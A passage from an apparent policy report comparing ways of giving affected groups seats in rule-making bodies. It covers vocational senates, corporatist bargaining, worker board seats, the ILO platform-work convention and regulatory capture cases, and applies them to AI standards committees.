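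The Seanad can delay an ordinary bill for 90 days, after which the lower house can override it. The Seanad rarely uses this power, because the prime minister's 11 appointees usually give the government a majority. Senators have rejected only two government bills since 1937. One, in 1959, would have led to the abolition of proportional representation in lower-house elections. The lower house overrode the Seanad, but voters then rejected the change in a referendum. The bill would have gone to the voters anyway, so the Seanad's rejection delayed the government and perhaps lost it some public support.

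In 2013 the government asked voters to abolish the Seanad. They rejected the proposal by 51.7% to 48.3%, a margin of about 42,500 votes on a turnout of 39%. The result is weak evidence that the public accepted the vocational panels, because many opponents of abolition campaigned for a reformed Seanad and others distrusted a government that wanted to answer to one chamber instead of two. Article 19 of the constitution allows parliament to let vocational groups elect some senators directly, without a referendum. No parliament has used this power, perhaps because the politicians who would have to pass the law would lose votes by it.

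### Slovenia: a chamber that can ask for a second vote

Slovenia's National Council, which dates from 1992, comes closer to what Ireland's constitution had promised. Employers have four members, employees have four, and farmers, craftsmen and the independent professions share four. Six more come from non-commercial fields such as universities, schools, health care and culture. Organisations in each sector appoint delegates, who elect the members. As in Hong Kong's corporate constituencies, workers who belong to no organisation have no part in the election.

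The other 22 members represent local areas and can outvote all 18 functional members. Even voting as a bloc, the functional members need at least three local members to join them for a majority of the full council. Employers and employees have equal numbers, so neither can use the council against the other without persuading members who have no direct stake in the dispute. A single industry would find it difficult to capture the council, and would gain little by doing so because the council cannot make law.

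The National Council's main power is a suspensive veto. Within seven days of a law passing, it can require the lower house to vote again. A majority of those voting is enough to pass a law the first time, but the second vote requires a majority of all 90 deputies, or 46 votes. A law that passed by 40 votes to 30, with 20 deputies absent, would therefore fail unless its supporters found six more votes. If it had passed with 50 votes, the veto would delay it by a few days and cause the government some embarrassment.

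The lower house passed the law on same-sex marriage on 4 October 2022 to comply with a ruling of the constitutional court. The National Council vetoed it a week later, and the lower house passed it again on 18 October. The veto did not delay same-sex couples' weddings, because the ruling itself had allowed them to marry since July.

Following particular objections, such as those from hospital staff, through the council's opinion and into the wording of the law would give better evidence of the council's influence than counting successful vetoes. A minister who expects a veto may change a bill in advance, which the count would miss. A vetoed law may also fail because too many deputies were away that day, even if nobody found the council's reasons convincing.

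### Expertise, moderation and continuity

Kwok and Chow observed that functional members in Hong Kong were diligent where their sectors' interests were at stake. Defenders of functional seats think that members who know an industry or profession from the inside improve the law, and this diligence fits their view, but one would expect the same from a lobbyist. A doctor who works hard on a health bill and ignores one on shipping could be applying her expertise or protecting her profession. Better evidence of expertise would be a member using his knowledge to support a measure that was good for the public but bad for his sector.

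Small electorates do not always choose the insider, either. In December 2025, Hong Kong's tourism constituency elected Vivian Kong, an Olympic fencing champion whom The Standard describes as parachuted into the race. She beat an industry expert, a director of a travel and technology company, by 131 votes to 23, though she may prove an able promoter of the city.

Supporters of functional seats argue that members for business and the professions moderate a popularly elected majority. Chinese officials have defended the seats as a source of "balanced participation", and business leaders feared that a fully elected council would bring high taxes and expensive welfare. The members' record does not fit this argument well. Latter, a former deputy chief executive of Hong Kong's monetary authority who was not hostile to business, found that the functional members' recommendations leaned towards more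 government intervention in the economy than was traditional in Hong Kong. Two other contributors to Loh's book, Jake van der Kamp and Carine Lai, give examples of members who pressed for public money for their own industries while opposing spending on public services.

Continuity is the best supported of the three claims, at least as a description. The commercial constituency that went uncontested until 2021 had the same member, Philip Wong, after every election from 1991 to 2008. The seat of the Heung Yee Kuk, a council of rural leaders with about 150 electors, passed from Lau Wong-fat to his son in 2016. Members who serve for a long time can build up knowledge of law and procedure. Long service can also mean that the electors are too few, or too closely connected, for anyone to challenge the member. Ireland's university Senate seats are a better model, because some senators have kept theirs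 for decades while facing real opponents at each election.

### Brazil: sector elections in a technology body

The case for expertise is stronger where the work is technical. Brazil's government created the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) in 1995 and at first appointed its members. A decree of September 2003 gave it 21 seats and introduced sector elections. Government representatives hold nine seats. Business elects four members, civil society organisations four, and the scientific and technical community three, and the last seat goes to an internet expert.

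Organisations register to vote in their own sector. The decree divides business further, giving one seat each to internet access and content providers, telecommunications operators, makers of equipment and software, and companies that use the internet. This is a useful precaution, because the largest operators might have won all four seats if business had voted as one electorate. With separate seats, a telecoms operator that wants to charge websites for faster delivery will face a delegate representing the content companies that would have to pay.

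No sector has a majority. Even if the nine government members vote together, they need two more votes, and the business members need seven more. The committee usually works by consensus, which gives the smaller groups a reason to stay.

CGI.br also has its own funding. A non-profit company, NIC.br, carries out the committee's decisions and runs the registry for .br addresses, of which there were about 5.4 million in September 2024. Registration fees pay for this work, for security and traffic-exchange services, and for surveys of internet use. NIC.br's voting members are the serving members of CGI.br, so the sectors' elected representatives control the organisation that carries out their decisions. The consumer groups on European standards committees are in a much weaker position.

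CGI.br's best-known text is a list of ten principles for governing the internet, which the committee adopted in 2009. One is that networks should not favour some traffic for commercial or political reasons. In 2014 Brazil's congress included a similar rule in the country's main internet law, and required the president to consult the committee before making exceptions to it. The committee probably influenced the law, but so did a long public consultation online, and it would be hard to tell which of them led to which clauses. The committee's adoption of the principle is some evidence against capture, since telecommunications operators had a seat on the committee and had the most to lose from the principle.

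The government's role has caused the sharpest dispute. In August 2017 the ministry responsible for communications opened a public consultation on changing the committee's structure without the committee's prior agreement. Civil society members protested that the ministry was trying to weaken them. The sectors elected their members under rules set by presidential decree, which a president can amend without a vote in congress. A company that created elected seats on a body overseeing its model specification would have the same power to redesign them, unless it made a commitment that outsiders could enforce.

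Only organisations vote in CGI.br's elections, so a Brazilian who uses the internet every day but belongs to no registered association has no say in who represents users.

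## Corporatism: rules negotiated by employers, unions and governments

Unlike Brazil, Austria leaves few working people without an association, because the law makes them members. Almost every private-sector employee belongs to a Chamber of Labour, pays it 0.5% of wages up to a ceiling, and can vote for its assembly every five years. Almost every business belongs to the Economic Chamber, and farmers have their own chambers. The Austrian Trade Union Federation, which employees join by choice, is the fourth of what Austrians call the social partners. Since the Second World War, the four have negotiated many economic and social laws before parliament voted on them.

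Schmitter (1974), in *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, defines corporatism as a way of representing interests in which the state recognises a small number of organisations, each with compulsory membership and an internal hierarchy. The state gives each one a "representational monopoly", so that no other organisation speaks for its category. In return, the organisation accepts some control over how it picks its leaders and what it demands. Under pluralism, the usual alternative, any number of voluntary groups compete for members and lobby the government without needing a licence. A new association of loan applicants could start lobbying immediately in a pluralist system, but in a corporatist one it would first have to win state recognition or persuade an existing chamber to take up its cause.

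No country fits the definition exactly. Schmitter found the general pattern in democracies such as Austria and Sweden, but also in Spain and Portugal, which were dictatorships when he wrote. Mussolini, Franco and Salazar all used compulsory organisations to control workers and employers, and the word "corporatism" still carries that association. In the version that grew up in democratic Europe after 1945, by contrast, organisations accept that parliament has the final say and remain free to refuse to cooperate, according to Streeck and Kenworthy's *Theories and practices of neocorporatism* (2005).

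### What each side gives and gets

Collective agreements cover about 98% of Austrian employees, although only about a quarter belong to a union. Employers must belong to the Economic Chamber, which negotiates for them, so an agreement binds nearly every firm in its industry. The law also extends the agreement to employees who are not in the union. The metalworkers' union usually opens the yearly wage round by negotiating with the chamber's section for its industry, and other industries take the result as a guide.

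Members seem to accept compulsory membership. When critics attacked it in the 1990s, the Chambers of Labour put it to a vote of their members, and about nine in ten of those who voted chose to keep it. This is better evidence of legitimacy than most such bodies have, because the voters were the people who paid the levy.

Governments also need cooperation from these organisations. In the 1970s many tried to reduce inflation without raising unemployment, which required unions to ask for smaller pay rises than they could have won. A government could not order this without ending free bargaining, so it offered unions tax cuts for low earners, better pensions or more spending on training in return. In this political exchange, as Streeck and Kenworthy call it, union leaders could offer restraint only because their members were able to strike.

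The exchange puts leaders under pressure both from members, who want them to press their demands, and from ministers and employers, who reward them for moderating those demands. A leader who listens only to her members may have little to offer in negotiations, but if she moves too close to the ministry, her members may stop following her, and any deal she signs will then be of little use.

### Conditions for a deal that holds

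An organisation has most reason to consider the public when its members are a large part of it. Olson argued that such "encompassing" organisations bear much of the harm they cause. A union that represents 2% of a country's workers can win a pay rise at everyone else's expense, but if a union represents 80%, its own members will pay most of the resulting price increases.

The organisation must also be able to hold its members to an agreement. Britain's Trades Union Congress supported pay limits from 1975 but had little power over its member unions. In the winter of 1978–79, many of them went on strike against the government's 5% limit. Streeck and Kenworthy observe that negotiated incomes policies were hard to transfer to countries like Britain, where interest groups were fragmented and used to confrontation.

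Finally, the state has to be able to act if the talks fail. Otherwise, whichever side prefers the status quo can wait. In January 2017 the Austrian government asked the social partners to agree by the end of June on a minimum wage of €1,500 a month, and said it would legislate if they did not. They met the deadline with a plan to introduce the minimum through collective agreements. They might have agreed without the threat, but employers who refused would have risked a law they had not helped to write.

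Later experience casts some doubt on how strict these conditions are. In the 1990s several European governments negotiated pacts on jobs, pay and social security, partly to qualify for the single currency. Streeck and Kenworthy report that the way a country's unions were organised seemed to make little difference to whether it reached a pact. A shared emergency can apparently bring fragmented organisations to an agreement. It is less clear that they could keep up the years of routine rule-making that a standards committee does.

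### Wages, jobs and the hump

The best-known test of corporatism concerns the level at which unions bargain. A union at a single firm has to be careful about demanding higher wages, because if they push up the firm's prices, customers will go to a competitor and members may lose their jobs. An industry-wide union faces less risk, because all the firms can raise their prices together and customers have fewer alternatives.

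Suppose a pay rise in one industry would cost consumers €100 million in higher prices. If the industry union's members make up 5% of consumers, they would pay only €5 million of that. A national union whose members made up 80% of consumers would have to weigh €80 million of a similar cost against the gain in wages. Competition restrains small unions and broad membership restrains national ones, but neither has much effect on an industry union, which falls between the two.

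Calmfors and Driffill (1988), in *Bargaining structure, corporatism and macroeconomic performance*, ranked 17 rich countries by how centralised their bargaining was, from Austria (most centralised) to Canada (least). Countries near either end tended to have lower unemployment than those in between, so the relationship between centralisation and unemployment was hump-shaped.

With 17 countries, the result depends heavily on how researchers classify a few of them. The economist David Soskice objected in 1990 that employers in Japan and Switzerland, which Calmfors and Driffill had placed near the decentralised end, coordinated wages informally. If these two countries count as coordinated, much of the evidence that decentralised countries perform well disappears, and more coordination looks better. Calmfors later surveyed the theory in *Centralisation of Wage Bargaining and Macroeconomic Performance*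 and found so many different effects that it was hard to draw clear policy conclusions. The main trade-off appeared to be between keeping wages down overall and letting them adjust between jobs.

Most studies that Streeck and Kenworthy reviewed linked corporatist wage-setting to low unemployment or low inflation in the 1970s and 1980s. The link weakened in the 1990s, when inflation fell across rich countries and wages grew slowly even where bargaining was fragmented. One study of that decade found no effect on unemployment. Few researchers had checked whether centralised bargaining restrained labour costs, although the whole theory depends on it. But Shorman's 2018 working paper on European countries found the hump robust.

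The evidence on inequality is more consistent. Pay differences are smaller in countries with corporatist wage-setting, perhaps because unions want smaller differences and central negotiations make differences easier to see. But comparing countries can still mislead. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) describe a study of individual workers in 18 countries that they did with Suresh Naidu. They found that the direct effect of a collective agreement on the wages of the workers it covers was too small to fully explain the lower inequality in countries where such agreements are common.

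None of these studies measured the quality of safety rules, but the reasoning behind the hump suggests a danger for AI committees that represent a single industry. If vendors of hiring software negotiated a standard with the employers who buy it, both could save money by dropping an expensive test, and job applicants would suffer the consequences. A body that also represented applicants would have to take those consequences into account. Separate negotiations in each industry might be worse for applicants than either strong competition between vendors or one broad agreement.

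### People outside the organisations

A broad organisation can still neglect people who have no secure place in it. In 2005 the political scientist David Rueda divided workers into insiders, who have secure jobs, and outsiders, who are unemployed or in insecure work. Insiders benefit from laws that make dismissal difficult. Outsiders may gain more from public spending on training and job placement, but insiders help pay for it through their taxes and may then face more competition for their jobs.

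Rueda examined opinion surveys and yearly data from 16 rich democracies between 1973 and 1995. Left-wing government was associated with stronger job protection but not with more spending on training and job placement. Both should have increased if left-wing parties served all workers equally. Rueda argues that these parties treated insiders, the workers with secure jobs, as their core voters.

His evidence is about parties, so it does not directly show what unions do in negotiations. But parties and unions draw on many of the same people, and Streeck and Kenworthy describe a similar problem in corporatist systems. They say corporatism may, in the long term, widen the gap between well-represented insiders and outsiders. Outsiders who cannot find work do not benefit from lower pay inequality among people with jobs. Streeck and Kenworthy also note that traditional corporatist arrangements represent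 women and immigrants poorly.

Compulsory membership reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An Austrian temporary worker belongs to the Chamber of Labour and can vote in its elections even if no union has tried to recruit her, but a school-leaver who has never had a job usually isn't a member. If the chamber negotiated rules on workplace software, it would therefore have a stronger incentive to demand human review of every dismissal than of every rejected job application.

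### Worker seats on German company boards

Germany reserves seats for employees on companies' supervisory boards, which appoint and monitor managers and approve large decisions. Employees elect a third of the board in many companies and half in those with more than 2,000 employees, though there the shareholders' side can break a tie.

The effects of these seats are difficult to measure because companies that have them tend to be larger and older than those without them. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) avoids this problem by studying a German reform that was a political compromise. Until 1994, almost all German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats, whatever their size. The reform ended this requirement for corporations registered from 10 August 1994 onwards, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep their worker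 directors permanently. Two similar companies that registered a few weeks apart could therefore have different boards for decades.

The researchers used wage data from social security records to compare corporations registered in the two years before the cutoff with those registered in the two years after it. To check for the effect of company age, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. They found no sign that founders had delayed registration to avoid worker directors.

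Firms with worker directors paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more, depending on the method, and none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The simpler comparisons ruled out an effect above 4%. Worker directors did not seem to win employees a larger share of a firm's success, either. Among corporations without them, those that produced 10% more value per worker paid about 0.7% more, and the relationship was almost the same among corporations that had them. Firms with worker directors also had, if anything, more capital, although critics had predicted that investors would hold back for fear that workers would take the returns.

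Evidence from other reforms is broadly similar. Jäger and Schoefer summarise a study of Finland and a comparison across European countries, and *Labor in the Boardroom* cites an older study of German heavy industry.

| Reform | Comparison | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1994: a third of seats ends for new stock corporations | Corporations registered just before and just after the cutoff | None detected |
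| Finland, 1991: right to representation in firms with at least 150 employees | Firms above and below that size | Small increase |
| Ten major reforms across 14 European democracies, 1960–2019 | Countries with and without a reform | None detected, with wide margins of error |
| Germany, 1951: half of seats in coal, iron and steel | Industries that the law did not affect | About 6% higher |

Judging by the last row, equal representation may achieve more than minority representation. This is the weakest evidence in the table, because it relies on industry averages, and coal and steel differed from other industries in many ways besides the makeup of their boards.

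*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) offers three explanations for the small effects. The laws give workers little authority, since shareholders can nearly always outvote them. Workers in these countries already have a good deal of informal influence. Unions and collective bargaining may also do much of what board seats would otherwise do.

A consumer delegate with one vote in 21 on an AI committee would have the same lack of authority. The other two explanations would not apply to her, because loan applicants have no informal influence over the firms that write scoring software and no union bargains for them. A seat might therefore add more for them than it did for German employees. A standards committee also votes on the text that affects applicants, whereas a supervisory board does not set wages. The German result is a good reason to doubt that a minority seat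 will redistribute much money, but a weaker reason to think it will leave a standard unchanged.

Worker directors might also influence more than wages. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* reports that minority seats may slightly improve job security and job satisfaction. Interviews and similar evidence suggest that worker directors matter more in a downturn, when they sometimes help to negotiate shorter hours or lower pay instead of redundancies. In Finland, firms and workers negotiate the form of representation and usually settle on a channel for sharing information, and productivity rose. This supports the case for advisory seats with full access to papers, which may do as much good as a vote that the majority can always defeat.

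### How the International Labour Organization made rules for algorithms

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency with 187 member states, applies the three-sided pattern to international law. Each state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to a yearly conference. The state must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with its most representative employers' and workers' organisations. Every delegate votes separately, so a country's worker delegate can vote against her own government.

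A convention, the ILO's form of treaty, needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments cannot pass one alone, because they have only half the votes. Employers and workers each have a quarter, so neither group can block a convention unless more than a sixth of the government delegates join it. Each group therefore has a reason to compromise before the vote.

The conference has recently used this procedure to regulate automated management. Delivery riders, drivers and people who do small online tasks often get their work from a platform whose software assigns jobs, sets pay and can close a worker's account. In 2025 the conference decided to develop a convention and a recommendation on this kind of work, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. It adopted the convention on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.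 If employers made up their usual quarter of the delegates, more than half of them voted in favour, even if all the opponents and abstainers were employers.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers self-employed workers as well as employees. States that ratify it must require platforms to tell workers, before they start, whether automated systems will monitor them or make decisions about their work, and how far this affects their working conditions. Platforms must also tell workers' representatives. A driver who is suddenly offered few or no trips because of an automated decision can ask for a written explanation. If the system withholds her pay or closes her account, she can ask for a review "as appropriate", and the state must ensure that the platform has "appropriate human involvement".

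Those last words leave much open to interpretation. De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision, because a second automated check would only repeat the logic of the first. A platform could reply that the text does not state this requirement. De Stefano assisted the Workers' Group in the negotiations, so his reading is informed but comes from one side.

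De Stefano had also written a draft convention at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation, with detailed procedures for consultation, collective bargaining and impact assessments when platforms use automated systems. The adopted text requires no impact assessment, and its only provision on bargaining is that states ensure "responsible use" consistent with basic labour rights. Employers also won a requirement that states protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. The draft expressed De Stefano's own views, so it is only a rough measure of what the unions gave up.

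The most important articles on algorithms cover responsible use, explanations and account closures. De Stefano reports that the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated them behind closed doors, in the presence of the committee's chair. Governments had fewer chances to put their views on record. The privacy probably made agreement easier, since a spokesperson can offer a concession in private that her members would attack in public. But it also means that a court interpreting "appropriate human involvement" will find little record of the discussion.

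It is unclear who spoke for the riders under the tripartite structure. Many platform workers belong to no union, and established unions and employers' federations hold most of the places at the conference. The drafters seem to have recognised this, because a state that wants to exempt some workers or platforms must consult the usual organisations and also, "where they exist", those that represent platforms and platform workers. But the article on implementing the convention mentions only the most representative organisations of employers and workers. Customers, whose ratings can cost a driver her income, had no votes.

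It is too early to tell whether the convention will improve anyone's work. It binds only states that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so not before June 2027. But it shows that employers and unions can agree on rules for automated decisions when both already have organisations and a procedure for bargaining.

### Who would bargain for the users of AI

In corporatist systems, a peak association is an organisation of organisations that represents a whole category, as a national union federation represents workers. AI developers could probably form one, because a small number of companies supply the most widely used chatbots. The association would find it harder to bind everyone who builds on a model that anybody can download to an agreement.

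Users have nothing similar. National consumer federations come closest, but "users of AI" include a pupil who wants help with homework, a radiologist who checks scans and a bank that scores loan applications. The bank's interests may conflict with those of its customers, who also use AI. A single federation could try to settle such conflicts internally, as union federations do between skilled and unskilled workers, but it would need a large staff and leaders all its members trusted.

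Even a well-organised federation of users would have little to bargain with. Unions gained their place in corporatist systems because workers could stop production. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after striking for nearly five months. Chatbot users can cancel their subscriptions, but a federation could hardly promise a company that they would stay, or credibly threaten that millions would leave together.

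People subject to automated decisions are even harder to represent. Nearly everyone applies for a job, a loan or a benefit at some point, so a chamber for all of them would have almost the same membership as the electorate, and it would be hard to say why it should represent them instead of parliament. Narrower chambers face a problem that Max Weber saw in older forms of corporatism. Assigning people to fixed groups works only in a fairly static society, because otherwise the state has to keep moving people between groups and creating new ones. A chamber for loan applicants would have this problem, since someone may be an applicant for three weeks and then not again for ten years.

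Austria's way of funding its chambers may be easier to copy than the chambers themselves. Employers deduct the Chamber of Labour's levy from wages, so no employee can leave the cost to others. A law could similarly make lenders pay one cent for each application their software scores. With 20 million applications, this would raise €200,000. That would be enough to keep an expert on the committee in the earlier credit-scoring example, where no individual applicant had a reason to pay for one. Applicants could not realistically elect the expert, so a regulator or consumer body would have to appoint her. She could advise the committee and scrutinise its work, but could not make commitments on applicants' behalf.

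Binding the firms that use AI is more realistic, at least where they already need a licence. A government could give legal force to an agreement between banks and consumer bodies on credit-scoring software, just as Austrian law extends wage agreements to a whole industry. No such mechanism exists for a company's model specification.

The state's threat to act is also weaker than it was in Austria in 2017. The AI Act allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies do not deliver. But when the standards were late, legislators postponed the high-risk duties, so vendors have less reason to fear that the Commission will step in. Most governments have not threatened to write specifications themselves, so a company loses little by refusing to negotiate them.

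The conditions are best met in the workplace, where unions and employers' associations already exist, can sign binding agreements and face governments that regularly pass labour laws. Rules on software that monitors staff or assigns shifts could fit into that system with few changes. Hiring software would fit less well, because the applicants it rejects never become employees and so would have no vote in the union negotiating the rules.

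## Capture: what happens when the regulated sit on the committee

The text of a standard for hiring software doesn't show whether the committee dropped a test because it did not work or because vendors did not want to pay for it. Anyone who suspects capture has to find out which, but researchers have often skipped that step.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every newcomer. Stigler concluded that established firms often prefer having the state keep rivals out to receiving a subsidy.

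A captured AI committee might therefore write a standard that is too strict. A large vendor could support a €2 million test because start-ups could not afford it, and a consumer delegate might gladly vote with the vendor.

Stigler's evidence was suggestive but uneven. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. There is no obvious safety reason for that difference. But states with better roads also had looser limits, which Stigler attributed to public concern about damage to weak roads. He also expected occupations to win licensing laws earlier in states where they were larger and more urban. Nine of his 22 estimates supported this and the other 13 were not statistically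 significant, so he conceded that the results "are not robust".

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object to the principle, used by Stigler and his followers, that researchers should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss also discuss an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the federal railway commission, because the commission would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

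To diagnose capture, Carpenter and Moss require evidence of a public interest, a policy shift away from it, and action by the industry that was intended to cause the shift and plausibly caused much of it. The account of the public interest must be specific enough to be disproved. They accept that this test will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are much more common. They also note that unions or activists can capture a regulator. A body that reserves seats for affected groups should therefore apply the same test to those groups.

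Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, which reduces the benefit of a regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Suppose a test for hiring software would prevent €100 million of harm a year and cost €30 million, a net benefit of €70 million. If vendors got it diluted so that it prevented €50 million of harm and cost €20 million, the net benefit would fall to €30 million. This would be weak capture, because abolishing the test would still make the public worse off. If the diluted test prevented only €10 million of harm and still cost €20 million, the public would lose €10 million a year, which would be strong capture.

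### Dentists who ruled on their competitors

Licensing boards give an occupation far more than one reserved seat. State boards regulate nearly a third of American workers, according to *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth 2017). The libertarian Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* reports that the law gives current practitioners a majority on about 85% of boards.

North Carolina's dental board had six dentists elected by other dentists, a hygienist elected by hygienists, and a consumer member appointed by the governor. The state's dentists began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people who were not dentists were charging less for the same service. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board opened an investigation led by a dentist, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part.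 From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the competitors to stop, and many warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also suggested that shopping centres consider evicting the competitors. The competitors left the market, according to the Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015).

The case nearly meets all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. Customers had an interest in cheap and safe whitening, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, found ample evidence that non-dentists provided it safely. The letters took that choice away. Evidence of intent includes the complaints about price, the fees that most board members earned from whitening, and a remark by the board's chief operations officer that it was "going forth to do battle". The dentists may still have sincerely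 believed that whitening was dentistry, since the law did not specify whether it was. If the letters were capture, they were probably weak capture, because the board also kept unqualified people from drilling teeth.

The board claimed the immunity from competition law that states have. The court held by six votes to three that a board controlled by practitioners has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it, so the court did not have to decide what the dentists intended. A supervisor from outside the market must review the substance of a decision and have the power to veto or change it, and an unused power is not enough. The board had avoided such a review by sending letters instead of proposing a formal rule, which would have gone to a commission appointed by the legislature.

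Justice Alito, in dissent, called this a "rather crude test for capture". He asked whether a "controlling number" of practitioners had to be a majority, or whether an obstructive minority or a chair who set the agenda could also control a board. He also thought it reasonable for a state to let dentists regulate a technical profession that lay people know little about. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* partly supports this view with a formal model in which an industry that can influence a regulator has more reason to supply useful information, so a regulator immune to influence is not always best. But the dentists could have explained the risks of whitening without the power to threaten their competitors.

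Research on licensing suggests that consumers pay for such barriers and may get little in return. The Institute for Justice's *Gatekeeping Benefits Gatekeepers* cites a 2015 White House paper that found licensing raised the cost of services by 3% to 16%. Its *Appendix C* lists a study of dentistry by Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle that found no effect on dental health, and a study of nurse practitioners that found no effect on mortality or malpractice lawsuits. *Raising Barriers, Not Quality* (Sweetland and Carpenter, 2022) also found that licensing did not improve services, although it describes earlier research as mixed. The institute campaigns against licensing, so its choice of studies deserves some suspicion. More importantly, this research measures the effects of licensing, not the effects of who sits on the board.

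*Public Members on Medical Licensing Boards and the Choice of Entry Barriers* (Broscheid and Teske, 2003) compares the requirements for becoming a physician in the 50 states between 1986 and 1993. Boards with public members tended to have requirements with an educational justification. Where boards were more independent of the state, or medical associations gave more to political campaigns, the requirements were harder to justify. This is some evidence that public seats help, although a state that appoints public members may also supervise its boards more closely.

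Boards can also lack the public members they are required to have. The Badger Institute, a Wisconsin think tank that favours less licensing, found that the state's boards routinely broke a law requiring public members. Industry seats may also be less open than they look. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* counts 96 instances in 23 states in which a trade association chooses the pool of candidates. The foundation litigates against such laws. If an AI committee let a developers' association draw up the shortlist for its industry seat, it would probably hear little from start-ups outside the association.

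### A boiler code and the men who interpreted it

An officer of a technical committee can harm a competitor without calling a vote, whereas the dentists needed a majority of the board. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers that most American states have made law. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices for decades. A smaller firm, Hydrolevel, developed a version with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

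The Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes what happened next. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter, as the rules required, to Hardin, who wrote the reply.

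Hardin avoided having to show his reply to the rest of the subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial". But it went out on ASME letterhead, signed by a full-time employee who had not checked it. The reply implied that a device with a delay would be dangerous. That did not follow from the code, because a device mounted high enough could wait and still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

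Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and complained. In June 1972 ASME told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. After a newspaper reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated, did not discover that James had helped write the original question, and commended him for his forthright conduct. His role became public in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

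This case has the clearest evidence of intent. The people who would benefit had arranged the first letter, and ASME's correction shows that it departed from the code. Carpenter and Moss have in mind the repeated bending of policy rather than a single letter, but there are signs of a longer pattern here. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products. The executive called this a "planned strategy" and linked it to a market share of more than 70%. He was arguing for a colleague's job, so he may have exaggerated James's influence.

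The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, even though it had gained nothing from the scheme. The majority reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent it from happening again. By then ASME had begun to publish all its written interpretations, and in a few cases the review before publication revealed technical errors. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought it unfair to expose a non-profit body to such damages for one fraudulent answer when it received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone.

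Neither a cap on manufacturers' seats nor a vote for consumers would have stopped James and Hardin, because nobody voted on the first reply. AI committees will face the same risk once their standards are in use. A vendor might ask whether a rival's way of testing for bias satisfies a clause on "appropriate" testing, and the answer could decide which product employers buy. A rule against answering questions about a competitor's product would have disqualified James. It would not have disqualified Hardin, whose employer did not make the device, so a second reviewer with no ties to either man would have been a better safeguard against him.

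### Advisers on medicines and their ties to companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a medicine. Industry representatives on these committees have no vote, while consumer representatives usually do. Companies could still influence the outcome of a vote through the physicians and scientists who cast most of the votes, because some of them receive consulting fees or research money from drug makers.

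In a 2006 *JAMA* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one adviser disclosed a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but advisers with conflicts rarely stepped aside. The researchers recounted the committees' votes on particular drugs without the advisers who had conflicts. This usually made the margin less favourable to the drug, but it did not change the majority at any meeting.

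Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study in *The Milbank Quarterly* covered a longer period, from 1997 to 2011, and separated different kinds of tie. An adviser with no ties had about a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. Advisers with ties only to that company had about a 63% chance, and those who sat on an advisory board only for that company had about an 84% chance. Advisers who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. At these rates, about nine advisers with ordinary exclusive ties, or three from the company's advisory board, would add one expected vote in its favour. This helps explain why Lurie and colleagues found that votes leaned towards the company but no results were reversed.

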